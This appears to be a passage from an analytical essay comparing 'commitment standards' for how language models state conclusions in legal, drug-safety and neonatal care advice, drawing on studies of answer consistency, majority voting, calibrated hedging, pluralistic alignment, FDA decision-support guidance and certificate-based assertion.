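Kirchhof and colleagues then tested whether 20 models could summarise the range of answers they might give. Asking for a summary directly didn't work, and neither did letting the models reason first or training them for the task. The replies looked like summaries, but the possibilities they listed were arbitrary and didn't match the answers that sampling produced. Sampling several answers, pasting them into the conversation and asking the model to summarise them did work.

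The likely reason is that when a model answers directly, its conversation doesn't contain the other texts it might have produced. To describe them, it would need an internal estimate of its own spread and a way to put that estimate into words. When the model is given the sampled answers, it only has to summarise them, and models summarise documents well.

For the Colorado question, software could collect 20 answers and have the model tell the client how many favoured each side and why. But the operator would have to pay for 20 answers to deliver one. This also wouldn't help with a VALUEPRISM dilemma that a model answers identically every time, because even a perfect summary would be an unqualified recommendation.

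### When the answer settles

A model that hedges partway through an answer can use only what it has computed so far, so it matters when its preference settles. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. "Commit" here means that the model's probabilities have settled on an answer, not that anyone has become answerable for it.

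The model had to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even, or which of two sums was larger, and to end a short fixed-format reply with a verdict. At each token before the verdict, the researchers computed how strongly the model leaned towards continuing with "yes" or "no":

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A δ of 2 corresponds to about 88% for "yes", and a δ of −2 to about 88% for "no". They counted the model as committed from the first point where δ favored its eventual answer by at least 2 and that answer kept the lead from then on.

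On average, the model committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens before stating its verdict, which appeared 37 to 54 tokens into the reply. The gap was shorter with stricter formats but did not disappear. On the comparison task, the model was right 84% of the time. In eight wrong replies, it had settled on the wrong answer about 19 tokens before stating it. The measurement therefore tracks the answer the model is about to give, right or wrong. When the researchers altered the model's internal state to push δ one way, δ moved but the final answer didn't reliably change, so they don't claim that this preference causes the answer.

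If long legal answers behave the same way, a hedge based on the probability just before the verdict would reflect the 98% or 2%, not the 70%. The experiment can't confirm this because the model always took the most likely token, so it gave only one reply to each problem. Zhang and colleagues call random sampling an important extension. A researcher could stop a legal answer at several points and resample the rest from each to find where in the analysis the two conclusions diverge.

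### From short facts to professional advice

Nearly all of these tests use short questions with one correct answer. The 2024 study deliberately left out ambiguous questions, and Yona, Geva and Matias set aside long answers and contested claims. SelfReflect used three collections of factual questions. MetaFaith's ten sets included MMLU, a multiple-choice collection that covers some law and medicine, but none contained cases that divide professionals. None of the four studies used anything like the appeals with dissents or the VALUEPRISM dilemmas, where a client most needs to know about the spread.

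The measurements would also need to change before they could be applied to advice. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader gives to a claim being true. That is clear enough for a date of birth. But for "the State should prevail", a reader might be estimating what a court will decide, which side has the better argument, or how many lawyers would agree, and these estimates could differ.

Counting contradictions also misses changes in the strength of a verdict, because answers that name the same winner count as agreeing. The forced choices in the legal and medical experiments missed these changes too.

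Averaging scores over the claims in an answer is riskier in long documents. Suppose a legal answer makes five claims. Four are settled background law that the model repeats every time and states flatly, so each scores 1. The fifth is a flat verdict with a confidence of 0.7, so it scores 0.7. The whole answer scores 4.7/5 = 0.94, which looks excellent even though the only claim the client asked about is overstated.

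## Commitment standards compared

A commitment standard is a rule that says what must be true before a system may state a conclusion flatly, such as "the State should prevail". Engineers, philosophers and regulators have proposed at least six, though few of them use that name:

- Fixed answers: the same question always gets the same answer.
- Majority voting: the system samples several answers and gives the most common conclusion.
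- Faithful uncertainty: the wording of each answer matches how likely the model is to repeat it.
- Range of opinion: the system gives a recommendation together with the other conclusions that competent professionals hold.
- Certificates: the system states a verdict only if it can show checkable grounds, and otherwise answers "Undetermined".
- Adoption: no verdict reaches the client until a named professional or organisation has made it their own.

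Three cases show how the standards differ. In the legal case, a model's answers split 14 to 6 in favour of the State. In the drug case, which is invented, a patient asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model says yes all 20 times, although the official label warns against combining them. In the care case, which resembles the premature baby case in VALUEPRISM, the model recommends comfort care all ten times, while doctors split 55 to 45. A standard passes a case if a single answer given under it doesn't mislead the client about whether the conclusion is right or how settled it is.

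### Giving everyone the same answer

The most direct remedy for varying answers is to make the model consistent. Engineers can make a model repeatable, but this slows it somewhat and helps only when clients type identical words. Training can also teach a model to give the same advice when the wording changes.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue for training models to answer consistently. They write that we would question the reliability of a professional who answered the same question differently on different days. They trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on pairs of questions that differed only in the asker's gender, such as which colleges a boy or a girl should choose for a master's degree in AI. The model wrote several answers to each pair, and the training made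 answers that scored above the group's average more likely. An answer scored well if it was rich in information and if the answers to the two versions were about equally rich.

Richness was measured by entropy, calculated from how often each symbol appears in the text. Before the training, answers averaged 4.56 for the male versions of the job questions and 4.62 for the female versions. Afterwards both averaged 4.56. The original gap could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

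The bigger problem is the measure itself, because opposite recommendations can get the same score. "Buy the bonds, not the shares" and "Buy the shares, not the bonds" contain the same words and letters, so they have the same entropy and would count as perfectly consistent in training. A smaller gap therefore doesn't show that two clients would get the same recommendation.

A better measure could correct that, and consistent answers have benefits. Two families in identical circumstances would get equal treatment, and nobody could keep asking until they got the conclusion they wanted. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, add that patients and doctors would distrust an AI radiologist that read the same X-ray in contradictory ways. But somebody still has to choose which answer to keep, and reusing one sampled answer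 to the legal question carries a 30% chance of giving every client the minority conclusion.

Pinhanez and colleagues also show how often a steady answer can be wrong. They asked several models each question from a four-option general knowledge test ten times, and called a model "sure" on a question if at least nine answers matched. At a temperature of 0.3, three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024, were sure on 96% to 99% of the questions. On 15% to 29% of the questions, they were sure and wrong. Raising the temperature to 1 cut that share from 15% to 10% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because some of its wrong answers began to vary. A user who asked several times could have taken that variation as a warning, which fixed answers would remove.

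In the care case, every family would get the same flat recommendation. Chandak and colleagues warn of a "monoculture at the point of care". A single chatbot does not provide the other views that patients ordinarily hear when they choose a doctor, when a care team discusses their case or when they ask for a second opinion.

### Letting the answers vote

A system can instead sample several answers and give whichever conclusion comes up most often. If each answer favours the State with probability *p*, an odd number *n* of answers produces a majority for the State with probability

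*m* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* answers favour the State. The conflict rate after voting is 2*m*(1 − *m*). The table assumes that the samples are independent and that the 14-to-6 split reflects a true share of 70%.

| Answers per vote | Chance that the State wins the vote (14–6) | Conflict rate (14–6) | Conflict rate (12–8) |
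|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% | 46% |
| 5 | 84% | 27% | 43% |
| 11 | 92% | 14% | 37% |
| 21 | 97% | 5% | 29% |

Voting with 21 answers almost removes the conflict on the 14-to-6 question, but the operator pays for 21 complete analyses to deliver one conclusion. Voting also helps least on the questions with the most conflict. It works much less well on a question that splits 12 to 8, and on one that splits evenly, the conflict rate stays at 50% however many answers vote.

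Voting also makes the model's favourite conclusion more frequent without making it more likely to be right. Suppose the favourite is right with probability *h*, and the vote lands on it with probability *m*. The chance that the client gets the right conclusion is

*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)

In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, the models agreed with the courts about half the time. If *h* is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 for every value of *m*, so clients would get conflicting answers less often but correct answers no more often. In the drug case, every vote would be for the wrong answer.

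Voting helps a model whose wrong answers vary while the right one recurs. In Pinhanez and colleagues' test, a base Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters answered 43% of the questions correctly at temperature 1. The most common of its ten answers to each question was correct 57% of the time, counting ties in its favour. The gain almost disappeared in steadier models. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was right about 80% of the time with or without a vote.

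A vote also discards information that the operator has already collected. If 15 of 21 answers favour the State, the system could report that split to the client as a measure of doubt, instead of reporting only the winning answer.

### Wording the answer to match the doubt

Under faithful uncertainty, the client in the legal case would read that the case is close but the State's side is slightly stronger, much as a tax lawyer might write "more likely than not". The client learns which way the model leans and that it leans only slightly, so the standard passes.

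The hedge should also show why the model is unsure, as Yona and colleagues point out. In the legal case, a plain "I'm not sure" might suggest that the model lacked information a better search could find, when in fact the judges disagreed about how to weigh the same material.

This standard fails in the drug case. All 20 answers match, so "I am confident that these are safe together" describes the model's behaviour perfectly. But a professional opinion needs a basis in inquiry as well as sincerity, and faithful wording gives the client only something close to sincerity. A pharmacist who gave the same advice without checking the label couldn't excuse it as one of Yona and colleagues' "honest mistakes".

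The problem in the care case is harder to notice because nobody has made a factual error. The statement "I am confident that comfort care is the better choice" is accurate if the model would recommend comfort care again. But the family is likely to hear it as a report on medical opinion, and they can't tell from it that 45 in 100 doctors would advise the opposite.

### Presenting the range of opinion

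English courts already require an expert to summarise the range of opinion before giving a view. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes what a similar duty could mean for a model. It defines an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively or the overwhelming majority of people would accept it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but not conclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree. The paper calls the set of all reasonable answers the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time.

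A model can then be pluralistic in three ways:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable answer.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a particular perspective when someone asks it to.

In the care case, an Overton-pluralistic model would tell every family that doctors are divided between comfort care and continued treatment, and explain why. A distributionally pluralistic model would give each family one unqualified recommendation, comfort care for 55% of families and continued treatment for the other 45%. Two families with babies in identical condition would get opposite advice 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). Across thousands of conversations, the model's recommendations would accurately reflect the division among doctors, but each one would mislead the family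 by leaving out that division.

Chandak and colleagues criticise their models partly because repeated answers didn't match the doctors' proportions. That is a serious fault in a tool that simulates a population. Sorensen and colleagues recommend matching proportions for such uses, for example to try out a survey before giving it to people, but they warn against random variation where a model's behaviour needs tight control. If a one-sided adviser were made more random, each answer would still take one side, and families need a single answer that includes the disagreement.

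VALUEPRISM's models partly met this standard, since their written answers mentioned most of the values at stake. They averaged only 0.61 on a second score, which also reflects how much of the answer each value gets. Chandak and colleagues think the models may have given more space to the side they went on to choose. An answer can mention the opposing value and still give readers the impression that hardly any doctor would act on it.

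*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also acknowledges the danger of false balance. If a developer draws the window too widely, a fringe view appears as the equal of the consensus. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, although they note that models do this poorly. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the support figures are also uncertain because they come from samples of people. If 14 of 25 doctors choose comfort care, the true share among all doctors could be anywhere from about 37% to 73% at the 95% confidence level. A report on such a panel can safely say that doctors are closely divided, but not that 56% of doctors recommend comfort care.

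Developers also need a way to determine the window. One method is to survey people, group their answers and drop those with too little support. A cheaper method that Sorensen and colleagues mention is to sample the model several times and train it to combine the samples into one answer. This would work in the legal case, where 20 samples contain both conclusions, but in the care case ten samples contain only comfort care, so the window would contain only that answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives without a second model to merge them. Such training still needs a source of perspectives other than the model's own habitual answers.

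### One recommendation or a list of options

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to decide when medical software may give a single recommendation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded certain decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. Software that meets the Act's conditions is exempt from the rules for devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes two relevant conditions. The software must support or provide recommendations to a health professional and let the professional independently review the basis for them, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

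FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted "recommendations" strictly, treating software as a device if it gave a "single, specific, selected output or solution rather than a list of options" (quoted in FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports critics' objection that developers would have to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best course.

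FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. It still holds that software fails the condition if it gives a specific output or directive. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition, FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't plan to apply the device rules. For example, software could recommend one approved drug for a clinician to consider. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) stresses that FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the statute. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* warns developers against the common belief that any single recommendation is now acceptable.

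The revision addresses the complaint about artificial lists, and it draws a line similar to the one between correct and reasonable answers. The care case has two appropriate options, so recommending only comfort care would fall outside the exception. However, FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate", and the National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one.

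A developer might try to fill that gap by testing the software repeatedly, but consistent answers from one model don't show that doctors agree. In the care case, the software would recommend comfort care ten times out of ten, and the developer could report that only one option was appropriate, even though a panel of doctors would have identified two.

The FDA's exclusion also covers only software meant for health professionals, who can compare a recommendation with their own training. A patient who asks a chatbot the same question has less to compare the answer with, so the case for showing more than one option is stronger for patients.

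### Requiring a certificate

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, would forbid a machine from stating a flat verdict on a high-stakes matter unless it can produce a certificate, a record of grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. He held that you may assert that a number with some property exists only if you can construct one, and deny it only if you can show that such a number would lead to a contradiction. If you can do neither, you may not assert or deny that it exists.

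Jülich illustrates the rule with a fictional chatbot and a cabinet secretary who leased oil reserves to a company on favourable terms. Citizens ask whether he behaved corruptly. A published standard breaks the question into parts: the secretary held office, he did the company a favour, he received a benefit worth at least $500,000, and he received it in exchange for the favour. The early records put the benefit somewhere between $300,000 and $800,000. If [*ℓ*, *u*] is such an interval and *τ* is the threshold, the chatbot may treat that part as

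- established, if *ℓ* ≥ *τ*
- refuted, if *u* < *τ*
- undetermined, in every other case.

Here the threshold lies inside the interval, and no official finding connects the payments to the leases. The chatbot answers "Undetermined" and lists what is missing. A congressional committee later publishes subpoenaed documents that narrow the interval to $760,000–$840,000, and it finds that the payments bought the favourable terms. Every part of the standard for serious corruption now has support, so the chatbot may say that the conduct meets it. A citizen who accepts all the evidence can still ask who set the threshold at $500,000.

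Denying a claim is harder to justify than asserting one. If the records don't show a bribe, the chatbot still can't say that the secretary is innocent, because there might be a bribe that isn't in the records.

Jülich rejects several of the other standards as substitutes. He argues that giving the same answer every time does not entitle a system to assert it. He also thinks that "It is likely that the secretary behaved corruptly" can work as a verdict despite the hedge, and that the system must abstain when it does, which directly contradicts faithful uncertainty. Jülich has the better argument when the accusation is against a named person, since a reader may remember the accusation and forget the "likely". But if a client is deciding whether to pay for an appeal, a bare "Undetermined" leaves out an estimate that a good lawyer would give.

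He holds machines to a stricter rule than people because people can be held accountable for what they say. A journalist or expert speaks under a name and may have to correct a claim or face consequences for it. A machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody accountable for it, so he wants the grounds to be in place when the machine states it.

If a system never answered "Undetermined" and had a sound certificate for every yes or no answer, it would be a complete method for deciding the cases within its scope. Nobody has such a method for appeals that divide judges. A developer who insists on a verdict every time must therefore issue some verdicts without grounds, treat missing proof as disproof, or exclude the hard cases. A low rate of "Undetermined" is not a sign of quality on its own, because a developer can achieve it by declaring difficult questions out of scope.

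In the legal case, the rule yields "Undetermined" until a court decides. The ruling could then serve as a ground, much as the committee's report does in the example. The rule works best in the drug case, where the model's 20 matching answers don't count toward a verdict, which needs a source such as the official label. Jülich requires someone or something other than the model to check that the source supports the claim and applies to the case. Without that check, a model that misread the label could certify its own mistake. A certificate shows only that the verdict follows from the declared record, so it can't correct a source that is wrong.

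The care case shows the main drawback of abstaining. No record establishes which choice is right for the baby, so the system abstains, but the baby is still on a ventilator and the treatment continues. Jülich accepts that abstention isn't neutral, and gives the example of a benefits office that must decide a claim by a legal deadline while its system returns "Undetermined". He also expects systems to return this answer more often for groups that official records cover poorly, and asks institutions to track this and offer those people a quick route to a human decision.

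### Requiring someone to adopt the answer

The remaining standard puts a person or an organisation between the model and the client. It follows Sparrow and Flenady's view that somebody has to accept responsibility for what a machine claims. The FDA's condition that a professional must be able to review the basis of a recommendation applies a similar idea to medicine. Jülich cautions that certificates and responsibility can't replace each other. A certificate only gives the reader grounds for a claim, and a signature only gives them somebody to hold to account.

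How much the client gains depends on what the signer has done. In *Caveat Lector*, Mik (2024) tells anyone who relies on a model's legal text to verify every sentence. She argues that fluent writing discourages checking and that less competent readers find fewer errors. She also observes that many legal questions have more than one defensible answer. This limits her remedy, because a lawyer who checks every sentence will catch an invented case, but two drafts with opposite conclusions can both pass the check.

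In the legal case, the lawyer has to do more than verify. The lawyer can write down a conclusion before opening the model's draft, or ask the model for the best draft on each side and choose between them. In the drug case, ordinary checking is enough, because a pharmacist who looks at the label will see the warning.

In the care case, if the doctors who review the model's advice defer to it, every family hears that comfort care is better. If they follow their own judgment, about 55% of families hear that and 45% hear the opposite. Either way, each doctor can sincerely adopt the advice as their own, but a family learns that doctors are divided only if its doctor says so.

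An organisation can also adopt a system's answers in advance. Prabhune and colleagues cite a tribunal in British Columbia that found liability for a chatbot's misstatement. Such liability gives a wronged client someone to claim against, but it doesn't ensure that the answer is sound.

A rule that sends every verdict through a professional takes up professionals' time. People often turn to a chatbot because they can't get or can't afford an appointment, and the rule takes away what they came for. Some of them would move to a general chatbot that the rule doesn't cover.

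### The three cases side by side

| Standard | Legal case: splits 14 to 6 | Drug case: wrong 20 times out of 20 | Care case: same 10 times out of 10, doctors split 55 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers | Fails: hides the split and may fix the minority side | Fails: repeats the error | Fails: hides the doctors' disagreement |
| Majority voting | Fails: hides the split | Fails: the vote is unanimous | Fails: the vote looks like consensus |
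| Faithful uncertainty | Passes | Fails: confident and wrong | Fails: confident and one-sided |
| Range of opinion | Passes | Passes if the range comes from outside the model | Passes if the range comes from outside the model |
| Certificate | Passes, but gives no estimate | Passes if the check is independent of the model | Passes, but gives no help with the decision |
| Adoption | Passes if the lawyer weighs both sides | Passes if the professional checks the label | Passes if the doctor mentions the disagreement |

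Fixed answers, majority voting and faithful uncertainty all fail the drug and care cases because they use only the model's own answers. Twenty matching answers look the same whether the label supports or contradicts them, and ten matching recommendations look the same whether or not doctors agree. More samples or better wording can't change this. To pass, a standard must use an outside source, such as a panel of doctors, an official record or a professional who looks for herself.

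The failure in the care case is more likely to go unnoticed than the drug error. A label, a pharmacist or a patient's illness will eventually expose that error. An unqualified recommendation of comfort care is medically reasonable, so a reviewer looking for mistakes will find none, and the family has no reason to suspect that another doctor would have advised them differently.

### Which standards work together

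Voting and fixed decoding can hide the doubt that faithful uncertainty is meant to express. If a developer who has adopted faithful uncertainty adds a vote of 21 answers to the legal case, the system favours the State 97% of the time. "I am confident" then counts as faithful wording, although 30% of the underlying answers still favour the advertisers. If the developer fixes the decoding, the system gives the same answer every time and never has to express doubt. A developer who wants honest wording therefore needs to measure how much the sampled answers vary before applying a vote or a fixed seed.

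Voting and faithful wording are compatible if the system reports the vote count. The same 21 answers can determine both the conclusion and how strongly to hedge it, and a lawyer deciding whether to adopt a draft could see that six or seven of them reached the opposite conclusion.

A system can meet the certificate requirement and still report a range of opinion. Under Jülich, a system that answers "Undetermined" may add descriptive information if that information has its own certificate. A published survey can certify that a panel of doctors was closely divided over a similar case, though no record can certify that comfort care is right for the baby. The family would get no verdict, but a reliable account of the disagreement would be much more useful to them than "Undetermined" alone.

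Fixed answers make more sense after someone has approved the content than before. Prabhune and colleagues' best examples of answers that should never vary are company policies, warranty terms and financial disclosures. In each, someone has already approved the right content, so any change to it is an error. A pharmacist could likewise approve a warning about two drugs, and the system could then repeat it word for word.

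### Facts, judgment calls and value choices

The standards suit different kinds of question. Facts, such as whether a drug label warns against a combination or when a deadline expires, can be checked against records, so a certificate is possible and worth obtaining. The FDA's exception for a single appropriate option also fits these questions, because listing alternatives to a correct answer would be false balance. Where such records are lacking, as with a rare drug that nobody has studied well, faithful uncertainty is the best remaining choice. It can't catch errors the model makes consistently, but it does mark answers the model would contradict if asked again.

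Judgment calls, such as who should win an appeal, depend on how competent people weigh material they all accept. A certificate can cover the quotations and the cases cited, but not how they were weighed. The client needs a conclusion with a stated level of confidence, the best argument against it and, if the stakes justify the fee, a lawyer who has weighed both sides and will answer for the result.

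Value choices depend on what matters most to the person who has to live with the decision, and even a large majority of doctors couldn't settle that for a family. A model should at least give the range of opinion here. With steerable pluralism, it could also explain which option fits a family that puts survival first and which fits one that puts the baby's comfort first. Chandak and colleagues consider there to be limited evidence that models can do this, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* cautions that a changed answer doesn't prove that the new one represents the perspective faithfully. Reversing a morally important sentence usually left the recommendations in VALUEPRISM unchanged, so a family that states its priorities can't assume that the advice reflects them.

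Most real questions mix fact, judgment and values. The baby's chance of survival is partly a matter of record, her likely impairment is a judgment, and the choice between the two options depends on values. A good answer would apply a different standard to each part, which requires sorting the parts correctly first.

The consistency of a model's answers can't separate value choices from facts, because it makes a value choice look like a fact. Panels of physicians can separate them, but this takes time. The 25 physicians in VALUEPRISM each spent about an hour, unpaid, judging 50 cases, or roughly half an hour of physician time per case. A hospital could spend that much time on the dilemmas it sees every month, but not on every question a patient might type.
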